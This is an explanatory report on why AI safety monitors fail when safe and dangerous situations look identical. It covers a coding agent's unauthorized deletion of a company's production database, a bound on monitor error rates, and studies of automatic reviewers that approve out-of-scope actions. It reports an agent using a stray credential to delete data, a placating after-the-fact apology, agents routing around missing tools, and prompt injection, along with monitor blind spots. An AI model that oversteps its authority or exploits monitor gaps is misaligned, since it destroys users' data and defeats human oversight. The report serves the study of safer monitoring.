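# Safety monitoring when identical observations can hide different levels of risk

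## What does it mean for two situations to look the same and differ in danger?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and calling online services. Some of these actions can destroy things, so people who deploy agents often add a monitor, a person or program that watches the agent and can allow its actions, block them or escalate them to someone with more authority. Under action-level review, the monitor judges each proposed action separately, before it runs, using the context supplied with it. The evidence the monitor sees may fit a harmless situation and a dangerous one equally well, a problem robotics researchers have known about since the early 1990s.

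### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of how that data was deleted in April 2026. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use. After running into a credential mismatch, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. The request consisted of the operation name volumeDelete and the identifier of a storage volume, a string beginning 3d2c42fb. That volume held the production database, the live records that customers' businesses ran on. The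 request deleted the data and the backups attached to the volume in nine seconds.

Reports differ on the details. Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, dated the deletion to the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, gives 25 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps. Techzine reported that some of the missing months could not be fully recovered. This probably describes the situation before Railway stepped in, because Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your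 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back up with all its data.

Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had done it. In a long apology, which Crane called a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether other environments shared the identifier. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science pointed out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that they tend to placate the user. Faced with an angry owner and a deleted database, a model might well write the same apology whether it had made a wrong assumption about staging or had not considered environments at all. Crane's own account supports the part of the apology that says nobody had asked for a deletion, but no published record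 settles the rest.

A person can make the same mistake without any agent. Eleven days earlier, Railway customer antjanlaban had a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same path (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The customer removed one with the same volumeDelete operation, but it was the one with the production data. The right and wrong requests differed only in an identifier, so a reader could not tell which was which without looking it up.

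The danger of a request can change while its text stays the same. On the day of the PocketOS deletion, a volumeDelete call took effect at once and the customer could not undo it, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same operation. Abdelwahab reported that, within days, Railway extended the 48-hour window to calls like the agent's. A monitor reading only the text of the call would have found no difference before and after this change.

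### Perceptual aliasing

The *state* is everything about the world, the task and the agent that determines what an action will do, whether or not anyone can see it. The *observation* is what the monitor receives about the state, such as a command, a log line or a tool's output. In the PocketOS case, the contents of the volume were part of the state, and the line with the identifier was the observation.

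Whitehead and Ballard (1991) introduced the term perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their simulated robot looked at piles of coloured blocks through two movable markers. It registered a few general facts about the scene and the details of only the two marked objects, 20 bits in all. Two different piles could produce the same 20 bits, and one pile could produce several readings, depending on where the markers pointed. The term covers both cases. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that aliasing "can be a blessing or a curse." It helps when the merged piles differ only in irrelevant ways, because the robot then has a smaller problem to solve.

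Whitehead and Ballard showed the curse with a simple task. A learner moves left or right along a row of positions numbered 0 to 6. The goal, at position 6, is worth 5,000, and a position's value is multiplied by 0.8 for each step from the goal, so position 2 is worth 2,048 and position 5 is worth 4,000. Suppose the learner perceives these two positions as identical. It stores one blended value for both, which is too high for position 2 and too low for position 5. From position 3, stepping back to position 2 now looks better than stepping forward, because the blended value makes position 2 seem closer to the goal than it is. Whitehead and Ballard found that a learner that starts with the best policy moves away from it, then keeps switching between policies without settling on one.

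In that task, moving right is correct at both confused positions, and the harm comes from the averaged values. A robot example from 1992 is closer to a monitor's problem. The robot can see only forward, and whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which its view doesn't show. From here on, this report uses "perceptual aliasing" in a narrower sense, to mean that two or more states that call for different decisions produce the same observation.

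*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where a system's internal representation fails to separate physically distinct situations. It treats this as a safety problem when those situations require different actions to satisfy a constraint. The paper distinguishes several causes, which also apply to monitors. The observation may lack the relevant fact. The system may receive the fact but lose it in its representation, as when a reviewer receives a long file listing and misses the line that mattered. Or the fact may have appeared earlier and the system failed to connect it with the present step. Better reading or better memory can fix the last two problems, but not the first, because the fact never reached the monitor.

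Whitehead and Ballard studied an agent that learns from its own actions, and most of the differences between that agent and a monitor make the monitor's task harder. Their agent could run many trials and learn from its rewards that something was wrong, but a monitor cannot allow production databases to be lost while it learns to recognise them. Their agent could also move its markers and look again. Their method relies on this, and it assumes that every state has at least one available view that represents it properly. A monitor that receives only the text of a command may have no such view.

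Aliasing requires only a decision and an observation that leaves open which decision is right, so the observer need not be the one who acts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies an outside observer, a human who rates an AI system's behaviour and sees only a sequence of observations. The human must assign probabilities to the sequences of states that could have produced them. In one of the paper's examples, more than one account of what the human values fits the same ratings, even when the analysis correctly models the human's limited view.

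### The model behind the problem

Planning theory models decisions under hidden state as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought POMDP methods from operations research into artificial intelligence. The paper begins with a robot finding its way around an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The model has the following parts, each shown with a monitor's version.

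- **States.** All the ways the world could be. For the monitor, these include what volume V contains and what the agent is trying to do.
- **Actions.** What the decision-maker can do. The monitor can allow, block or escalate.
- **Transitions.** For each state and action, the probability of each next state. If the monitor allows the deletion, V and its contents are gone in the next state.
- **Observations.** What the decision-maker can receive, with the probability of receiving each one given the state and the action taken. Aliasing enters the model at this point, when two states give the same observation.
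- **Rewards.** A number for each action in each state. Losses count as negative rewards.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state. Kaelbling and colleagues use a version in which the observation arrives after the action, whereas a monitor reads the command before deciding. They note that an equivalent model can tie the observation to the earlier state, so the difference does not matter.

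Since the decision-maker cannot see the state, it works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states given everything observed so far. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A simpler example has four squares in a row, three of them empty and identical-looking and one containing the goal. A robot that initially knows only that it is not at the goal gives each empty square a probability of one third. Later observations and actions change these probabilities.

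Kaelbling and colleagues argue for keeping the whole probability distribution over states because the most likely state is not enough in general. Good behaviour also depends on how unsure one is. A lost robot should perhaps stop and read a sign, but it cannot work that out from a single best guess about its location. They also considered the simplest alternative, a rule that chooses an action using only the latest observation. Such a rule does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they called "hardly a promising approach." Action-level review comes close to this rule when each action is supplied with little context.

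Writers on language-model agents now use the same model. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports growing agreement on describing such an agent as a control system operating within a POMDP, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A monitor also has only a partial view, and the agent is one of the things it can't fully observe. *ProbGuard* (2025), on monitoring agents while they run, accordingly defines the system's state to include both the agent and its environment. The agent and the monitor can hold different beliefs about the same volume, and both can be wrong.

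### What can be hidden from a monitor

For an AI agent, the most obvious thing that can be hidden is what an action will affect. The call in the PocketOS case named a volume but no environment. Railway's developer guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, treats a volume in a particular environment as a separate item, called a volume instance, but the deletion operation applies to the volume and all its data. Even someone who knew the guide thoroughly would have had to look up what this volume was for. The problem is not limited to Railway. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, records the changes each command makes to a workspace, because safe and unsafe courses of action can both look plausible and differ only in their lasting effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) goes further and gives the approver a report of what a command did in a trial run.

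The monitor may also lack information about the *authorization scope*, the set of objects and operations that the user has permitted. This scope may differ from what the agent's credentials allow. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway had issued it with access to everything in the account, so Railway's system accepted the deletion just as it would have accepted one from a routine script. Written instructions also leave gaps. The rule that the agent quoted in its apology forbade destructive git commands (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most people would still read the rule as covering it, but a monitor that has only the wording must infer this.

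The agent's knowledge and intentions are even harder to establish from outside. The same deletion call could come from an agent that had looked up the volume and found only test data, from one that had guessed, or from one pursuing an aim its user would reject. Abdelwahab contrasted a person at a keyboard, who knows why they are running a command, with an agent, which works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. For the reasons already given, the apology is weak evidence of what the agent knew or intended in the PocketOS case.

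These unknowns can occur separately, so a monitor may know a lot about one and nothing about another. The customer with two volumes was allowed to delete either of them and knew what the deletion was for; only its effect was hidden. An agent could also delete a worthless volume that nobody had allowed it to touch, which would do no damage but would still be outside its scope.

### A worked example

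Suppose an agent cleaning up a staging environment proposes "delete volume V". There is a 98% chance that V holds only disposable staging data and a 2% chance that it also holds production data. The monitor can allow or block the call, and the losses, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | V holds only staging data (98%) | V also holds production data (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block | 5 | 0 |

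The 5 units stand for the delay and annoyance of stopping useful work, and the 1,000 for the loss of the production data. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any incident or experiment. As in the PocketOS case, the dangerous state is uncommon, and a mistake in that state does far more harm than a mistake in the other (here 200 times as much). Of 1,000 such proposals, about 980 would be harmless and 20 would be harmful.

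The call "delete volume V" reads the same whether or not V holds production data. A monitor that estimates a 2% chance of production data before reading the call should therefore still estimate 2% afterward. If it acted only on the most likely state, it would allow every such call, including the 20 in 1,000 that destroy production data.

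## How well can any monitor do when it cannot tell the two situations apart?

A monitor can make two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions that it allows, and its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Blocking everything brings the miss rate to zero, and allowing everything brings the false-block rate to zero. How low both rates can be at once depends on how closely the inputs from dangerous cases resemble those from safe ones.

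### The limit on the two error rates

Write x for everything the monitor receives about a proposed action: the command and any logs, files or instructions that come with it. Let D(x) be the probability of receiving x in a dangerous case, and S(x) the probability of receiving it in a safe case. The monitor blocks x with probability q(x). This is 1 for an input it always blocks, 0 for one it always allows, and something in between if it decides partly at random. Then:

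miss rate = sum over all x of D(x) × (1 − q(x))

false-block rate = sum over all x of S(x) × q(x)

Since the probabilities D(x) add up to 1, adding the two lines gives:

miss rate + false-block rate = 1 − sum over all x of q(x) × (D(x) − S(x))

The errors are smallest when the last sum is largest. To make it as large as possible, the monitor should block every input that is more common in dangerous cases and allow every input that is more common in safe ones. The sum then equals the total of D(x) − S(x) over the inputs where D(x) is larger. Statisticians call this total the *total variation distance*, or TV. No choice of q can make the sum exceed it, so:

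miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between how often a set occurs in dangerous cases and how often it occurs in safe ones. It is 0 when every input is equally common in both kinds of case, and 1 when no input can come from both. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive the inequality from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result on testing one hypothesis against another. They also show that 1 − TV is the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all inputs of the smaller of D(x) and S(x).

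In the running example, the monitor receives the same words in both cases, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the two error rates add up to 1. A monitor that blocks 30% of these calls misses 70% of the dangerous ones and stops 30% of the harmless ones. One that blocks 90% misses only 10% of the dangerous calls but stops 90% of the harmless ones. The same tradeoff appears in practice when testers pair a dangerous task with a safe one that leads to the same command.

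In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language models on cases built to have a TV of 0. Each model read a short exchange in which a customer of a shared service asked for a stored personal detail and the assistant gave a value. The value belonged either to that customer or, in a leak, to another one. A coin toss decided which of two equally plausible values belonged to whom, so the text held no clue. The models' average accuracy was 50.5%, counting leaks and clean exchanges equally. When Xu let them answer that they could not verify the case, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Unable to tell leaks from clean exchanges, two of the models erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean exchanges.

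### Why a stronger monitor does not escape it

The derivation makes no assumption about how the monitor arrives at q(x), so the inequality holds for every q, including that of a stronger model. Longer reasoning does not help, because the monitor reasons from x, which is identical in both cases. The derivation also covers random choices, since q(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

A majority vote among several reviewers cannot distinguish the two situations if every reviewer sees the same evidence. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of competent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided their votes are independent given the true state of the world. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors usually vote on a shared body of evidence, which breaks this assumption. Ten reviewers reading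 one deletion call also share their evidence, so their majority blocks the call with some probability that is just another q(x). Voting can average out the reviewers' individual slips, but it cannot reveal what the volume contains. Escalating to a person has the same weakness unless the person can find out more than the monitor could.

A monitor could do better with ten different observations. Researchers who study the detection of AI-written text use the same bound, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between human and AI writing grows as the detector receives more independent samples from the same source. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the number of samples needed for reliable detection grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If that distance is half as large, the detector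 needs about four times as many samples, and if it is 0, no number of samples is enough.

A monitor might also try to infer the missing evidence. Xu told models to imagine how the service would have replied if the other customer's data had been different, and then to compare the two replies. Accuracy stayed at 50.4%. The models mostly repeated the value they had already been shown, so the imagined value matched the one the service would have returned only 1.2% of the time. Guessing among the four plausible values would have matched 25% of the time.

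Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, reach a related result for agents whose behaviour is partly random. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers a slot on Tuesday. A safe assistant could sometimes make this offer, and so could a leaky one whose offers depend on the private reasons. Any monitor that sees only this run will therefore either raise a false alarm if the assistant is safe or miss the violation if it is leaky, depending on whether the monitor responds to the offer with an alarm or with silence. TV can still be above 0 because, as Xu notes, a record that does not prove a violation may still be more common among violations than among clean runs, and a monitor can use that difference.

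### Choosing between the errors

The bound gives the lowest possible total of the two error rates, but it does not tell the monitor which error to prefer. That depends on what each error costs and how common danger is. Let p be the monitor's belief that the action is dangerous, H the harm if it allows a dangerous action, and c the cost of a wrong block. Allowing has an expected loss of p × H, and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. Blocking is better when (1 − p) × c is less than p × H, which rearranges to:

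block when p > c / (H + c)

With the figures from the running example, c is 5 and H is 1,000, so the threshold is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. The monitor's belief is 2%, which is above the threshold, so it should block every such call. Blocking has an expected loss of 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 units per call, compared with 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for allowing. Blocking is the right decision each time, even though 98% of the blocked calls are harmless.

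Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The conclusion is sensitive to the formula's inputs. If the harm from a wrong block exceeded about 20.4 units, perhaps because constant interruptions led people to switch the monitor off, it would be better to allow every call and accept the occasional loss of production data. The base rate matters just as much. In a company where only 0.2% of such volumes held production data, the belief would fall below the threshold, and the monitor should allow the same text. A monitor tuned on a test set where half the cases are dangerous would estimate a 50% chance of danger for this call, which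 is far too high for either company. Elkan derives a formula for correcting such estimates when the base rate changes.

### Calibration and discrimination

The cost rule needs a reliable probability. A monitor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often danger occurs, so that 2% of the actions it rates at 2% are dangerous. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this is useful in decisions because someone who acts on calibrated probabilities suffers, on average, exactly the loss those probabilities predict. In the running example, a monitor that gives every deletion call a 2% probability of danger and blocks them all will lose an average of 4.9 units per call, as predicted.

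A monitor that always answers 2% still can't tell one call from another, so it has no *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to dangerous cases than to safe ones. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) separates discrimination from calibration by splitting a forecast's average squared error into the natural variation in the outcome, minus the part the forecast explains, plus a penalty for poor calibration. The constant 2% forecast explains none of the variation and has no calibration penalty, so its error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. This is far below the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give, but only because dangerous volumes are rare.

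Calibration also does not show why a monitor fails to discriminate. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian and Urner, 2024) gives an example with two equally common inputs, −1 and +1, where the first always has label 0 and the second always has label 1. A predictor that outputs 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, yet any cut-off applied to its output is wrong half the time. This predictor fails because it ignores an input that determines the answer, whereas with the deletion call the input gives no information about the answer. Forecasts would look equally well calibrated in both cases, so good calibration is no evidence that the monitor has used all the information it had.

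Conversely, a monitor with good discrimination can still make bad decisions if it compares badly scaled probabilities with the decision threshold. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes a model that predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two groups of patients whose real risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the groups correctly, but a doctor who treats anyone above 20% would treat neither group, even though the first group's real risk is well above that threshold.

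### When the inputs partly differ

In practice, the safe and risky situations seldom look exactly the same. A volume may have a revealing name, or the agent may have said why it wants to delete it. An earlier version of Xu's test gives this objection some support. Two leading language models judged all 40 sets of handwritten cases impossible to decide from the text. A simple statistical check then found a usable clue, which was that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs.

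The bound already allows for this, because TV can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose some volumes in the running example carry a "prod" tag that the monitor can see. Careless copying has put the tag on 10% of the harmless volumes, and it appears on either 60% or 90% of the volumes that hold production data.

| What the monitor sees | TV | Lowest sum of error rates | Belief with tag | Belief without tag | Best policy | Expected loss per call |
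|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0 | 1 | – | 2% | Block all | 4.9 |
| Tag on 60% of dangerous volumes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.9% | Block all | 4.9 |
| Tag on 90% of dangerous volumes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 15.5% | 0.2% | Block if tagged | 2.5 |

The weaker tag, in the middle row, is informative but does not change what the monitor should do. An untagged volume still has a 0.9% chance of holding production data, which is above the 0.5% threshold, so the monitor should keep blocking every call. Acting on the weaker tag would lower the sum of the error rates, but the monitor would miss 40% of the dangerous calls, which is too many given the losses assumed here. The stronger tag lowers the chance for untagged volumes below the threshold and roughly halves the expected loss. Even then, in every 1,000 calls, the monitor allows two dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 98 harmless ones. Partial evidence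 helps when it is strong enough to change a decision, and when the possible harm is this large, the evidence of safety has to be very strong.

A monitor can also fail to use differences that are present in its inputs. Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts. The first is irreducible, because the inputs overlap. The second comes from missing background knowledge, when the input contains a distinguishing fact that the monitor cannot recognise. The third comes from poor use of a signal it could have recognised. To measure this third part, Xu made the leaked values obviously wrong for the question, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV was then 1, and a 20-line program caught every leak without blocking a clean exchange, while the nine language models averaged 60.9%.

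Xu closed most of that gap by adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind of thing for the question. The average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, but they stayed at chance on the cases with a TV of 0. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind today's best. Newer monitors may therefore use more of the signal, but their accuracy on the cases with a TV of 0 cannot improve.

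The PocketOS deletion shows how missing knowledge can look like perfect aliasing. A monitor could have recognised the danger from the identifier in the call only if it had a list of volumes and their contents. Supplying that list amounts to giving the monitor a new input.

More input never raises the lowest error an ideal monitor could reach, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes for longer texts, but the error may stay the same. For example, an explanation that a careful agent and a careless one would both write does not change TV. Xu ran the request a second time with the other customer's data changed, then gave the models both replies and a rule for comparing them. Average accuracy rose to 90.0%, from 50.4% when the models only imagined the second run. For the deletion call, the equivalent would be a read-only query that lists the contents of volume V.

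## Why do automatic reviewers approve actions that nobody authorized?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses an automatic reviewer, a language model that acts as the monitor. It is the best-documented monitor now in use, but it cannot run a read-only query to find out what volume V contains. Companies introduced such reviewers because constant requests for approval wear people out. Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they thought more carefully about plans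 than about single commands.

The replacement, auto mode, became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar reviewers.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code immediately runs read-only operations, such as file reads and searches. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer.

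The reviewer works in two stages. It first answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false-block rate on ordinary calls from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on dangerous ones from 6.6% to 17%. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

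As written, the reviewer's instructions are strict about permission. The reviewer must treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not cover deleting a batch of them. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the user never named that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

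### What the reviewer does not receive

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into approving something. It also removes everything the tools return, such as file contents, web pages and query results, because these can carry a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. Even if the attacker takes over the agent this way, the planted text never reaches the reviewer.

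Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this protection. If the agent proposes an action on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query result or made it up. The same problem arises in the running example. An agent that has just listed the volumes may have seen V described as disposable test data or as a copy of the customer database. The reviewer receives the same request and deletion call in both cases, even though the agent has seen the description. Here the aliasing results from a design choice made to resist attacks.

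Some evidence supports this choice. The reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the agent's prose and the tool outputs, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. An ideal monitor never does worse with more input, so the reviewer must have used the extra material badly. Anthropic also tested a version that withheld the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

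Anthropic has since started giving the reviewer a few selected facts again. The reviewer now receives the repository's current status before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and it receives the destination's status (public, private or trusted) before the agent publishes code. These facts give an attacker much less room to manipulate the reviewer than a whole web page does. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases before and after these changes, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The changes also included new rules on handling data, so the added facts may explain only part of the improvement.

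*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's reviewer reads tool outputs, cut to a limited length, and can run read-only queries of its own. Qwen Code, like Claude Code, withholds outputs from its reviewer. Researchers have also trained reviewers that read the earlier outputs, such as the small model in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its training examples include pairs with the same history, one followed by a safe action and the other by an unsafe one. These pairs teach a model to tell different actions apart in the same situation, but aliasing requires it to tell apart situations where the action is the same.

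### What the published error rates measure

Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, and they can all be correct because each was measured on a different set of dangerous actions.

The 17% comes from 52 real cases at Anthropic in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, and the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from 10,000 tool calls that Anthropic's employees made during ordinary work. Together, the two figures show that the reviewer can separate routine work from overreach conspicuous enough for someone to catch, but they provide little evidence of whether it can distinguish two similar requests when only one is acceptable. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but then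 treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning a forced push, which can overwrite a shared repository's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a test out of such cases. They wrote 128 prompts for routine operations work in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unacceptable ones. Part of this failure arose because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 changes. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

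Of the 160 changes it judged, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These two error rates add up to 102%, and blocking at random would give about 100%, so the reviewer got almost no useful information from what it read on these prompts.

Anthropic's study of human reviewers, by contrast, used clearly dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with such a command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode caught 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about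 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is good evidence that auto mode is better than a tired person at spotting danger that is visible in the command. The testers had none of their own data at stake, so owners might do better, but they would have to do far better to match auto mode. The study does not cover aliasing, because the dangerous commands looked dangerous. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for the study, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 1,053.

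Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

All these tests score what an agent actually proposed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests which unnecessary calls auto mode and four other defences would allow. In one task, the user asks the agent to update a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. Redirecting a different payment and checking the account balance both count as unnecessary, but redirecting the payment is weighted far more heavily because it could do more harm. Auto mode allowed about 30% of the unnecessary calls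 by weight, compared with 8% to 13% for the other defences in their standard form. It also refused the fewest calls that a task entitled the agent to make, between 4 and 8 out of 316. The standard is stricter than the one Anthropic designed for, and 73% of the labels rest on the researchers' own rules, without confirmation from the underlying benchmark. Still, the result fits those of the other tests, in that auto mode rarely interrupts legitimate work but leaves considerable room for unauthorized actions.

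### Rules that nobody wrote down

A reviewer might approve an action outside the authorization scope because it reasons badly, lacks facts about the target, or lacks the rule that makes the action unacceptable. None of these figures shows which explanation is right. Yang and colleagues tested these explanations separately by recording real decisions and then changing one condition at a time.

They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 prompts from the stress test, which ask the agent to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old files or remove branches. For each task, a reference answer lists the objects that the agent may change. An action is out of scope if it names any object not on the list. Each product's reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, with these results:

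| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

For each product, the two error rates add up to between 91% and 111%, again close to the 100% expected from random blocking. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers was more likely to block out-of-scope actions than authorized ones. The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, and decisions vary between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Codex had the highest miss rate even though its reviewer had the most information, but this comparison is rough because the agents and models also differed.

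Yang and colleagues then looked for the evidence a reviewer would have needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permitted deleting only files that the user owned, but the request did not include this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved the action.

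This is perceptual aliasing, with the user's permission as the hidden part of the state. A user who wants everything in the range deleted could make the same request as one who means only their own files, and the agent's command would be the same in either case. Inspecting the files might show that they belong to a colleague, but not whether the user meant to include them. Similarly, if volume V held only staging data and a colleague had created it, a query could establish both facts, but whether the deletion is acceptable would still depend on what the user meant by "clean up".

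If a missing rule is the main problem, a stronger model should not help much. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded decisions to a stronger model from each vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

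Giving reviewers more facts about the targets did not reduce misses overall either. When nine models reviewed the same actions under the same procedure, the average miss rate was 58% with only the request and tool calls, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with each target's current owner and status added as well. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

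The aliasing was only partial, however. The most accurate setting in the common procedure missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones. By the error bound, a total of 59% implies a TV of at least 0.41 in this sample (a little less if the best of ten settings did well partly by chance). Some of that signal may come from how vague the request was, which a reviewer can notice even if it cannot know the missing rule. Agents hardly ever proposed an out-of-scope action when the user named the target, but 31% to 75% of requests led to one, depending on the product, when the user gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my".

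One can fairly object to calling these approvals errors, because the stress test deliberately leaves the scope open and the reference answer then picks one reading. A careful human with the same material would also have guessed wrong some of the time. The 54% to 93% figures measure how often the three reviewers approve overreach when the answer depends on something the user left unsaid, not how often they do so in everyday use.

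### What changes when the rule is stated

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation directly by adding to each request one sentence stating the rule behind the reference answer. For a file cleanup, the sentence might permit deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to the authentication component, but it would not list those files. Each reviewer judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

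| | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. This means the sentence helped the reviewers tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, because a reviewer that had only become more suspicious would have blocked more of both.

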